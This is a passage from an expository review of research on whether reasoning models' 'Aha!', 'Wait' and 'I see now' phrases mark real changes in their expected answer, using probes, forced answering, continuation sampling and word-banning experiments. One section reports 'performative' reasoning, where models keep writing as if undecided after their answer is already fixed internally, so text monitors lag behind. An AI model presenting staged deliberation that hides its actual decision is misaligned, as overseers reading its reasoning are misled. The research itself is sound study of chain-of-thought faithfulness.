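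Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, used a more expensive method. They let a model continue many times from the same point and counted the final answers. This can give a very different result from forced answering. A model halfway through a long multiplication can only guess if it has to answer immediately, but nearly all its continuations may reach the same number. If $p_k(a)$ is the share of continuations from point $k$ that end in answer $a$, the change between two successive points is

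$$J_k=\tfrac12\sum_a |p_{k+1}(a)-p_k(a)|$$

If 70% of the continuations give the answer 12 and 30% give 18, and these shares then change to 20% and 80%, $J_k$ is 0.5. Measuring $J_k$ just before and just after an "Aha!" would be close to the test with fifty continuations inspired by the twenty-questions game, except that it compares final answers rather than ideas.

### On easy questions, the answer often comes first

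Boppana and colleagues took their easier questions from MMLU-Redux, a collection of mostly recall-based exam questions on 57 subjects. On these, the probe and forced answering predicted the models' final answers with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. The harder questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On these, all three methods had much lower accuracy at the start, and for R1 they improved at about the same rate.

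The researchers call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if it were undecided although its answer can already be read from its internal state. They measured this by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, the average difference between the slopes was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind the probe even on hard questions. The measure misses any constant lag, because a monitor that trailed the probe by the same margin throughout would score zero.

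The probe was trained only on MMLU-Redux and predicted only 68% of R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond, so it could have missed answers that R1 had settled on early. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave almost the same contrast for R1, 0.505 against 0.010.

One easy question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction didn't change. An "Aha!" anywhere in that trace couldn't have marked the moment R1 arrived at B.

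How easy a question is depends on the model. In R1's smallest distilled version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance on the same kind of question and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) used forced answering and found that the predicted answer never changed during the trace in about half of multiple-choice examples. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B settled early on wrong answers as well as right ones. The model wrote about two thirds of its reasoning after its answer was fixed when that answer was right, and 59% when it was wrong.

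### Realisations in confident and less confident traces

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini label three kinds of turning point, which they call inflection points. Backtracking means correcting an earlier step ("Wait", "Actually"), reconsideration means questioning one ("Hmm", "But wait"), and a realisation is a new insight that changes the direction of the reasoning ("I just realized", "Oh", "I see now"). Few other studies count insight expressions separately from revision markers.

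They then picked out the high-confidence traces, in which the probe gave the model's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 qualified. The table gives the number of inflection points per 1,000 steps, where a step is a paragraph of the trace.

| Type | R1, high confidence | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, high confidence | GPT-OSS, other traces |
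|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realisation | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| All | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* states that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but these figures support a weaker claim. In a high-confidence trace, the probability of the final answer can't move by more than ten percentage points, so a large belief shift is impossible. Inflection points still occur in these traces, and their overall rate is about half that in other traces.

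The abstract's phrase "almost exclusively" is easier to defend if we count the share of inflection points that fall in high-confidence traces. These traces seem to have been shorter, and the overall rates (38 per 1,000 steps for R1 and 89 for GPT-OSS) imply that they contained roughly 15% of R1's inflection points and 10% of GPT-OSS's. For realisations alone, the shares are about 15% and 3%. GPT-OSS's realisations come closest to fitting the phrase, but they are so rare that a handful of cases could change the figure.

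Even then, the other traces need not contain a large belief shift. They would include a trace in which the probe stayed at 85% throughout. The comparison shows that inflection points are more common when the model is less sure of its answer, but not that they accompany large belief shifts.

The labelling also makes a link between realisations and changes in the expected answer more likely to appear, because Gemini was prompted to be conservative and flag only genuine changes of course. An "I see now" followed by nothing new should not have counted, so the findings may not apply to every "Aha!" that a model writes.

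### The same trace or the same moment?

Suppose a model answers ten easy questions and ten hard ones. Each hard question produces a trace of 40 steps with one large belief shift and four realisations, all at random places. The easy questions produce neither. The presence of a shift and the presence of realisations are then perfectly correlated across questions. Within a hard trace, however, the ten steps after the shift contain one realisation on average, the same as any other ten steps. The difficulty of the question produced both, and the model's belief was no more likely to shift at the words "I see now" than at any other step.

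Researchers have to compare different moments within a trace to see whether the model's expected answer changes when it announces a realisation. Boppana and colleagues defined a probe shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability between one step and the next, and checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. They also checked whether probe shifts followed inflection points.

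The results were inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common after a probe shift as in stretches without one, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. R1's realisations showed no clear pattern on either dataset. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration followed 59% of probe shifts, compared with 35% of the stretches without one, but the relationship reversed on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS's inflection points also seemed to come before its probe shifts rather than after them. Different window lengths and thresholds changed the results substantially, and the researchers conclude that the timing varies between responses, datasets and models.

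Some traces do look like insight. One question asked what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. In Python 2, this line prints the first item of a list, and the probe at first predicted the matching option, B, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, where the line is an error because `print` needs brackets. Its text and the probe's prediction moved away from B at around the same time. So a realisation can coincide with a belief shift, but the counts are no evidence that it usually does.

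The evidence on timing is better for "wait". In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) used forced answering to track the probability of the correct answer and found that it often jumped suddenly. They compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B, one trained by DeepSeek on about 800,000 examples and the other, s1.1-32B, trained on only about 1,000 traces. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about one and a half times as often as DeepSeek's model. But a "wait" from DeepSeek's model was about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in that probability.

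Training on a thousand traces was apparently enough to teach the model to write "wait", but not when to write it. Hwang and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, so a "wait" may come shortly before a jump without helping to cause it. Still, the difference between two such similar models is hard to explain if "wait" is only a habit of style in both.

### A sudden change isn't always an insight

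Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced the model to answer after every sentence of a reasoning trace. In traces from the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in the model's confidence in its final answer was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence accounted for most of the increase. They kept only traces in which reasoning raised confidence by at least half, so some rise was guaranteed, but it could have been spread over many sentences.

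"Aha!" suggests a sudden change in the expected answer, but an ordinary calculation can produce one too. A model working out 347 × 29 has no answer until it adds the partial products, and then it has one all at once. Continuations sampled just before the answer appears could distinguish the two cases. They would already agree on the result of a routine calculation, but they should still disagree or fail before an insight.

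The commitment sentence came after 13 to 23% of the tokens in traces from Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43 to 68% in those from gpt-oss-20b. As in the traces that Cheng and colleagues studied, the models kept hedging and rechecking afterwards, although their expected answer hardly changed. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) found in *TERMINATOR* that "hmm" and "okay" were more common before the final answer first appeared, and "another" was more common after it. Many revision markers therefore come too late to accompany a change of answer, and readers can't tell which ones from the word alone.

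### Can the activations reveal whether an answer is right?

A model might have an internal indication that an answer is right or wrong even when its answer doesn't change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such an indication in six reasoning models. They split traces at expressions such as "wait", "double-check" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained an interim answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the answers. They trained a probe on the activations at the last token of each piece, often just before the model wrote one of these expressions.

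For the distilled Llama-8B model, the probe's AUC on MATH problems was 0.84, which means it scored a randomly chosen right interim answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time (chance would be 50%). Its scores were also well calibrated, so answers it rated at 80% were right about 80% of the time. The probe could partly predict whether an interim answer would be right even before the model had written it. However, the signal was less general than the paper's title suggests, since a probe trained on grade-school arithmetic had an AUC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

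Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model at the first interim answer that the probe rated at 85% or higher. This used about 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. The model had therefore been rechecking answers when its activations already contained good evidence that they were right. This may help explain why revision markers such as "Wait" follow so many correct steps.

### Sudden solutions without words

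Some models solve puzzles without writing any reasoning. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026), from William Gilpin's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, examined small looped models on Sudokus, mazes and other puzzles. Such a model starts with arbitrary activations and updates them in a loop until the solution they encode stops changing. On hard puzzles, a tiny difference in the starting activations could greatly increase the number of loops.

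The slow runs lingered near saddle points, which are states that attract the model from most directions but let it drift away in a few. When the researchers decoded these states, they found nearly correct solutions, similar to the almost-right ideas that people get stuck on. These included Sudoku grids with repeated digits and maze routes that led into dead ends.

Lai and colleagues didn't measure how abruptly the models escape, but the mathematics of saddle points gives a reason to expect a sudden-looking change. Close to a saddle, the distance from it grows by a roughly constant factor $g$ with each loop:

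$$\delta_n=\delta_0\,g^n$$

Suppose the model starts a thousandth of the way out and the distance doubles with each loop. It is about 3% of the way out after five loops and about 13% after seven, and by the tenth it has escaped. An observer would see a long standstill and then a leap, even though the same steady process runs throughout.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, did find abrupt improvements in a related Sudoku solver, the hierarchical reasoning model. On a typical hard puzzle, its error quickly fell to a fairly low level, stayed there for many rounds, and then dropped to zero almost at once. The average error over all puzzles, however, declined smoothly. Similarly, the gradual rise in R1's average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond may consist of sudden changes at different points in different traces.

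Ren and Liu interpret the leaps as lucky guesses rather than insights. The solver settles into the first stable state it finds, and if that state is wrong, it sometimes stays there. Relabelling the digits of a Sudoku gives the solver another chance without changing the puzzle's logic. Combining the results from several relabelled versions raised accuracy from 55% to 73%.

Models sometimes revise their answers selectively without putting the revision into words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that settled on one answer to a multiple-choice question and later switched to another in 32% of cases. In 72% of these switches, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. It tended to drop superficially attractive answers, much as a person does after a second look, and it was more accurate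 on the questions where it switched.

A trace without "Aha!" may therefore still contain a sudden solution. These puzzle solvers are far smaller and more specialised than chatbots, and nobody has linked a chatbot's "Aha!" to an escape from a saddle point. But a looped language model could in principle make such an escape between two tokens, and its text would contain only the result.

### The limits of probes

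A probe that predicts an answer may only be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and took the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate in its trace. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another of the same kind to predict its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time (chance was about 23%) and the second was right 22% of the time (chance was about 19%).

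This matters for realisations because "Oh, so it must be B" contains the name of an option. An answer probe's reading could jump just before "B" simply because the model is about to write it. The problem may be less serious for *Reasoning Theater*, whose probe combines activations from the whole trace. When Han and colleagues used a probe of that kind to test another model on MMLU, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. But they changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't say which change mattered.

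A powerful probe might also work out part of the answer itself. To check for this, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels, and it performed at chance on new questions. This check is weak because any probe, however powerful, would do the same. The agreement with forced answering is better evidence, because in forced answering the model produces the answer.

Finally, a model does not necessarily use everything that a probe can read from its activations. A probe could probably recover the length of a question, but the length may have had no effect on the answer. Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, a method called amnesic probing. They could remove the expected answer just before "Now I see it" and check whether the phrase becomes less likely. Steering experiments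 have tested in a comparable way whether a model's confidence affects its use of "Wait".

Forced answering shows that the model can use the information, but only after an interruption that would not normally happen. In two of R1's distilled versions, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the interrupted model relied too heavily on whatever it was computing at that moment. If so, the answer a model gives when interrupted may differ from the one it would otherwise have given.

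## Are answers better after an announced insight?

When people solve word puzzles, the answers they attribute to insight are right more often than the ones they work out step by step. If a model's "Now I see it" worked the same way, the answers that followed it should also be right more often. A change in the model's expected answer isn't enough to show this, because the new answer can be worse.

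d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, made the largest attempt to check. They examined more than a million reasoning traces and concluded that models seldom change strategy in mid-trace and seldom benefit when they do. Their evidence is mostly about revision markers. The phrases they searched for include "turns out" and "I now realize" as well as "wait" and "actually", but not "aha", and they don't report results for the realisation phrases separately.

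### How the study defined an "Aha!" moment

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used GRPO to train small models, chiefly Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tested them on 500 competition mathematics problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. They took up to 20 checkpoints from each training run. At each checkpoint, the model wrote eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures (a higher temperature makes the sampling more random).

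The basic unit of analysis is the reasoning shift, a visible change of strategy within a trace. Software first searched each trace for phrases such as "wait" or "this fails because". GPT-4o then classified whether the model had actually revised its plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or switching method. Doubtful cases counted as no shift.

An "Aha!" moment has to meet three further conditions, which apply to a problem $q$ at a checkpoint $k$ and not to a single trace:

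1. Prior failure: at every earlier checkpoint, the model solved the problem in less than a share $\delta_1$ of its traces.
2. Prior stability: at every earlier checkpoint, less than a share $\delta_2$ of the traces contained a shift.
3. Performance gain: at checkpoint $k$, traces with a shift are right more often than traces in general, by more than $\delta_3$:

$$P_k(\text{correct}\mid q,\ \text{shift})-P_k(\text{correct}\mid q)>\delta_3$$

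These conditions make "Aha!" moments rare almost by definition. By default, all three thresholds are one in eight. With eight traces per problem, prior failure then means that no trace at any earlier checkpoint was right. A performance gain requires at least one right trace, so each problem can have only one "Aha!" moment at any one temperature, and at most one in 20 combinations of problem and checkpoint could qualify. A search with slightly looser thresholds flagged 92 of 16,000 combinations in mathematics at the highest temperature.

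The definition also depends more on the training run than on a single moment of thought. A model that solved a problem by suddenly changing strategy at every checkpoint would almost never meet it, because the model would not have failed the problem at earlier checkpoints.

Eight traces are a small sample, so a single trace can produce a large "gain". In each of the five printed mathematics examples, only one trace in eight contained a shift, and it was also the only correct one, which makes the "gain" 87.5 percentage points. In one example, the model calculates an angle of −40°, then changes the answer to 40 on the grounds that an angle should be positive. The answer is correct, but changing the sign is hardly an insight. Two other examples count −1/27 and −1/8 as correct, although one problem asks for a sum of absolute values and the other for $\sin^3 18^\circ+\sin^2 18^\circ$. Neither can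 be negative, so either the grading or the printed record is wrong.

### Why the pooled gap misleads

Reasoning shifts occurred in about 6.3% of all the traces. The study's most striking result comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose answers were right 2.57% of the time when the trace contained a shift and 16.44% of the time when it didn't. The table breaks this down by kind of problem. (The counts of shifted traces follow from the published percentages.)

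| Problems | Traces | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 8,500 | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1,000 | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 45,800 | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| All | 723,200 | 55,300 | 2.57% | 16.44% |

Rush Hour puzzles account for about 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of those without one. The model almost never solves these puzzles, with or without a shift, so their larger share brings the average accuracy of traces with a shift closer to zero. If the traces without a shift had the same mix of the three kinds of problem as those with one, their accuracy would have been about 5.2%, and the gap would have shrunk from 13.9 points to 2.6.

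The effect varies too much between types of problem for a single figure, such as 2.6 points, to describe it. In mathematics, shifted traces are 18 points less accurate than the rest, while in crosswords they are right about twice as often.

The crossword advantage may come from the prompt. It had an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a solution failed a check. It also contained a worked solution to one of the test clues, "Shoe liner at home on fish", which goes through a wrong path and a re-evaluation before reaching IN + SOLE. One of the "Aha!" examples printed in the study reproduces this solution, including the words "wrong path". Each clue contributes 640 traces, and only about 200 crossword traces contained both a shift and a right answer, so this clue alone could have produced much of the advantage.

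### Harder problems can cause both shifts and errors

Even within mathematics, a gap in accuracy doesn't mean that shifts do harm. In an invented example where shifts have no effect, a model writes 1,000 traces on an easy problem and 1,000 on a hard one. It solves the easy problem 90% of the time and shifts in 20 traces. It solves the hard problem 10% of the time and shifts in 100. Of the 120 traces with a shift, 28 are right (23.3%), compared with 972 of the 1,880 without one (51.7%). The 28.4-point gap is entirely due to the difficulty of the problems.

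To deal with this, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used a regression that compares traces on the same problem and controls for temperature. The figures below are in percentage points, and a minus sign means that traces with a shift were right less often.

| Model and problems | Raw gap | Gap after controlling for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | −37.9 | −8.3 |
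| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | +10.5 | +3.3 (could be chance) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | −0.02 | −0.03 |

In mathematics, the control removes between half and four fifths of the gap, so the models tend to shift on problems they fail anyway. For crosswords, the sign of the gap depends on the temperature. At the highest temperature, the gap with the control is −3.1 points.

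In mathematics, a penalty of 5 to 8 points remains, but comparing attempts at the same problem is also flawed, because one attempt may have gone wrong before any shift happens. Suppose that a model tries a problem 100 times and takes a wrong turn in 40 of the attempts. It changes strategy in 20 of those 40, and 5 of these end up right. The other 20 stay wrong, and the 60 attempts without a wrong turn contain no shift and end up right. Attempts with a shift are then right 25% of the time and attempts without one 75% of the time, even though the shifts raised the number of correct answers from 60 to 65.

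In the planted-error test, OLMo-3 was about three times as likely to write "wait" after a faulty step as after a sound one. Shifts probably also tend to follow mistakes. If so, traces that contain them are already more likely to end in a wrong answer, and shifting could be associated with lower accuracy even if it helps.

### Small models, short traces and an uncertain judge

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's models are also a long way from R1-Zero. Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 31% to 35% in mathematics and from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords, and it hardly improved on Rush Hour at all. The models could write at most 750 tokens on a mathematics problem and about 300 on the others, while DeepSeek let R1-Zero write tens of thousands. A model with 750 tokens has little room to abandon one approach and carry out another.

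To see whether the pattern held for stronger models, the researchers also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The main text gives R1 a shift rate of 0.00–0.25% on the MATH-500 problems, but the table it cites gives 4.70–5.17%, and a summary table gives 4.96%. The higher figure is probably right, since the two tables agree. Two tables also give different rates for the researchers' own model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in mathematics at the highest temperature. One has 2.2% and the other, apparently for the same detector, has 0.3%.

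A bigger problem with the R1 result is that the model can't have been working normally. It solved only 54% of the problems when its trace contained no shift and 20% when it contained one, while Kou and colleagues measured 89.5% on the same benchmark for a much smaller model distilled from R1. The likely cause is the prompt, which required a fixed format and a short answer. The researchers also cut every trace to 4,096 characters before looking for shifts, so they would have missed any that came later in a long trace. Neither of R1's solve rates is much evidence of how it performs as people usually run it.

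GPT-4o's labels are another source of doubt. The researchers checked them against volunteers' judgements on 20 traces, and GPT-4o matched the majority on 18. But pairs of volunteers agreed only about 70% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If people who read the same trace often disagree about whether the model changed its strategy, a count of such changes can't be very exact.

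### Making a model try again

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also produced reconsideration on purpose. After a model had answered, they put the problem to it again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 percentage points. Crosswords gained 0.45 points and Rush Hour 0.01.

The gain in mathematics is the net result of a lot of changes in both directions. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. There were about twice as many wrong answers to start with, however. In proportion, about 23% of the wrong answers became right and about 23% of the right answers became wrong. The model was no better at rescuing bad answers than at spoiling good ones. If a share $a$ of the first answers is right, changes at these rates alter accuracy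 by

$$0.23\,(1-a)-0.23\,a=0.23\,(1-2a)$$

which is positive whenever the model starts out below 50%.

The same formula bears on the researchers' claim that reconsideration helps most when the model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

In the 20% of mathematics traces with the highest average entropy, accuracy rose by 15.4 points on the second attempt, compared with 5.8 points in the rest. But the high-entropy group also started with lower accuracy, at 19.7% compared with 35.9%. From those starting points alone, the formula predicts gains of 13.9 and 6.5 points. High entropy may therefore just identify the cases with more errors to correct.

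Results differed between the larger models. In the completed runs, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points, correcting wrong answers at about twice the rate at which it made right ones wrong. Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2 points because it made 37% of its right answers wrong and corrected only 22% of its wrong ones. The abstract's statement that triggered shifts "reliably" improve accuracy is therefore too strong. A second attempt with a neutral sentence in place of "Wait" would have helped to separate the effect of the word from that of a second try. Experiments that insert or delete the words themselves test this more directly.

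The second attempts do offer a further check on whether shifts cause errors. At the highest temperature, Qwen2.5-7B's first answers in mathematics were right 35% of the time after a shift and 65% of the time otherwise. When the model tried the same problems again, the figures were 45% and 65%. About two thirds of the gap carried over to the new attempt, which is what we would expect if the problems were hard and the shift was not to blame. (The argument is weaker if the model could see its first attempt, which the paper's description leaves open.)

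### Following one answer through a trace

Guo and colleagues compared answers within each trace rather than between traces, using AhaPro, their benchmark of 400 rebus puzzles. They compared the first answer that a model clearly favoured with its final answer. Final answers were right more often in all eleven models, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. For seven of the models, the gain could be due to chance. These include GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the largest gain but was measured on only 44 puzzles.

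Across all the models, both the initial and final answers are known for 2,304 attempts. Of the 1,560 attempts that began with a wrong answer, 115 (7%) ended with a right one. Of the 744 that began with a right answer, 33 (4%) ended with a wrong one. The models seldom corrected a wrong answer, but they did so more often than they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

This result is compatible with d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's, although the two seem to conflict. A model that revises its answer usually had a poor one to begin with, so it can improve on its first answer and still do worse than in attempts where it had nothing to revise.

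Guo and colleagues also scored the steps in between. At each point they gave the model's favoured answer ($q_A$), its use of the clues ($q_E$) and the fit between answer and clues ($q_V$) a score from 0 to 1, and averaged them:

$$Q=\frac{q_A+q_E+q_V}{3}$$

In one puzzle, the letters M and A sit inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first proposed "man-in-the-moon", which scored 0, 0.5 and 0.5, averaging 0.33. It then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully", read the picture as "M-A-in-E", and got Maine, which scored 1 on all three measures. A few lines later it wrote "Let us reconsider" and arrived at Maine again. Guo and colleagues counted the "No" as a substantive aha moment and "Let us reconsider" as an empty one.

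Across the eleven models they found 6,386 substantive moments, which ended in five ways:

| What happened | Share of moments |
|---|---|
| The model found a better state and kept it | 38% |
| The model found a better state and dropped it | 22% |
| The model found nothing better and kept its old state | 17% |
| The model adopted a change that made no difference | 18% |
| The model adopted a change for the worse | 5% |

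Models failed to adopt between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better states they found. GPT-5.5 had the lowest share, but it found only 39 better states, of which it dropped 3. ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro had the highest, dropping 653 of 1,084. A model can therefore write down the right idea and still give the wrong answer, and checking only final answers will miss the idea.

Of the 115 corrections, 103 came with an aha moment of the first kind in the table. This is weak evidence that the moments caused the corrections, because the overlap largely follows from how the researchers defined such a moment. They defined it as one that improves the score, and a right answer is worth a third of the score.

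Some proprietary models provided very little text to score. Traces averaged 154 characters for GPT-5.5 and 310 for Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were shorter still. Guo and colleagues ran all three with their separate reasoning mode switched off, so they analysed only a short explanation requested in the prompt. The models may have generated better ideas that they didn't write down, or they may not have. The labels also came mainly from language models. When two of these annotated the same 50 traces, they agreed on whether a trace contained a conflict in 94% of cases, but agreed less on individual moments.

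In a smaller experiment, the researchers looked at why models keep wrong answers. They stopped two Qwen models just after each had identified a conflict with its current answer, then restarted some of the attempts without the earlier reasoning but with the picture and a summary of the conflict. Both models kept their wrong answers less often without the earlier reasoning. The number fell from 34 to 15 of 60 cases for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and from 21 to 4 of 44 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Right answers became only slightly more common, rising from 6 to 11 for Plus and from 5 to 7 for Max, which could be chance. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors when the models had been on the right track.

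### Most second looks confirm the first answer

When reasoning models recheck an answer, they keep it in a large majority of cases. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked the answers in about 27,000 traces from eight reasoning models, including a later version of R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line in which the reasoning model reached an answer, and people who checked a sample accepted 94% of the marks. Kang and colleagues counted any text between one answer and the next as a reflection, so their results don't depend on "Wait" or any other phrase.

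Over 90% of the reflections returned to the same answer, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the models' tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues had called reflections of this kind superficial in base models, and here they are the norm in models trained to reason.

Models also reflected more on easier problems, where they reached an answer early and then kept checking it. The shifts in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's traces were concentrated on problems that the models tended to fail. These patterns are consistent if models recheck their answers when they are succeeding and change strategy when they are not. A count of "waits" that includes both could show almost any relation with accuracy, depending on the problems in the test.

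Reflections that only confirm an earlier answer still have some value. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used about 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Training on reflective traces also helped. The researchers took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them off at each of its first six appearances, keeping the total amount of training text equal. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the improvement, and later corrections for 0.3. Training on traces in which a reflection corrected a mistake worked no better than training on traces in which every reflection confirmed a right answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that long traces help because they show several ways to reach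 the same result.

The study overlooks insight expressions that come before the first answer, because it treats everything up to that point as ordinary reasoning. If a model is stuck, writes "Now I see it", and only then reaches its first answer, the study counts the whole episode as a good first try. An insight in the psychologists' sense, which takes a solver from no solution to a solution, would occur in this part of the trace.

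### A real change can be for the worse

Models sometimes reach a correct answer and then reflect their way to a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls this an "Oops Moment" and observed it while applying zero-RL to Qwen2.5-32B. In one trace, the model had the right answer, wrote "Wait, let me double check", added a condition about non-isomorphic graphs that wasn't part of the problem, and ended with the wrong answer, 15. In another, it re-examined a sound solution and changed its answer to 17. R1 failed in the same way when it tried to seat eight people at a round table.

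Qwen Pilot calls these moments prevalent. In AhaPro, models lost about 4% of their initially correct answers. Llama 3.1-8B lost 37% after a prompt to reconsider. How often reflection makes a correct answer wrong evidently depends on the model and on what prompts it to reflect.

An Oops moment may be just as real an internal event as a successful correction. The model has still changed which answer it is heading for, and a probe could well find a large belief shift at the "Wait". So worse answers after a phrase don't imply that no internal change accompanied it. Similarly, people's false insights can feel the same as correct ones.

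d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's own conclusion allows for this. They call reasoning shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior", and a symptom is evidence of the condition behind it. Whether instability is the right condition is less clear from their data. In crosswords, traces with higher entropy were more likely to contain a shift. In mathematics they were less likely to, with the odds falling by about 42% for each standard deviation of entropy.

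A correct answer after an announced insight also doesn't prove that the phrase marks a real event. In the trace where the model copied the INSOLE solution from its prompt, it tried a wrong path, said it was re-evaluating, and got the answer right. This trace was part of an "Aha!" moment by the study's definition, but the mistake, the change of mind and the solution were all already in the prompt.

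Researchers could test this better by sampling continuations from just before and just after a phrase and checking how many reach the right answer. If the share of correct answers fell from 80% to 30% after "Now I see it", the phrase would coincide with a large change in the model's likely answer, but the change would be for the worse.

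## Does the final answer depend on these words?

A model can write "Wait" before a right or wrong answer that it would have given anyway, so counting such words can't show whether they affected the answer. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that two models distilled from R1 were less accurate on AIME problems when their traces contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm". Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model. At the start of a paragraph, the model gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in those that ended in a right one.

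Although "Wait" is more typical of wrong answers, removing it may not make the model more accurate. When Hwang and colleagues prevented the model from writing the words most typical of wrong answers, including "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Banning the words most typical of right answers, such as "Therefore" and "Let", lowered it only to 80.2%. The likely explanation is that the model writes "Wait" more often when it is having difficulty, and that the word sometimes helps. The first ban also included "In" and "If", so the loss of hesitation words may not account for the whole drop. In s1.1-32B, which had learned from only about 1,000 traces, banning the words typical of wrong answers raised accuracy slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%.

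Researchers therefore have to intervene by banning a word such as "Wait", inserting it where the model didn't write it, or altering the whole step that it opens. Banning the word still lets the model use another phrase with the same meaning. Inserting the word also lets the model do more computation. Altering the step mostly tests the content that follows the word, not the word itself.

### Banning the words

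Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify". They did this by lowering the words' scores before the model chose each token, so that it almost never picked them. The ban also covered tokens that contained a listed word. Since "ah" and "now" were on the list, it should have blocked "Aha!" and "Now I see it", but the results don't show the separate effect of those phrases.

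The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the ban.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |

Traces became 13 to 31% shorter. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's average fell from 15,240 tokens to 10,548. Accuracy on the AIME tests changed too little to mean much, because each test has 30 problems and was run five times, so two percentage points are only three of 150 attempts. QwQ-32B evidently didn't need these words, but it did need much of its trace. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 73.3% to 46.7% when Wang and colleagues instead used a prompt that tries to skip the reasoning altogether.

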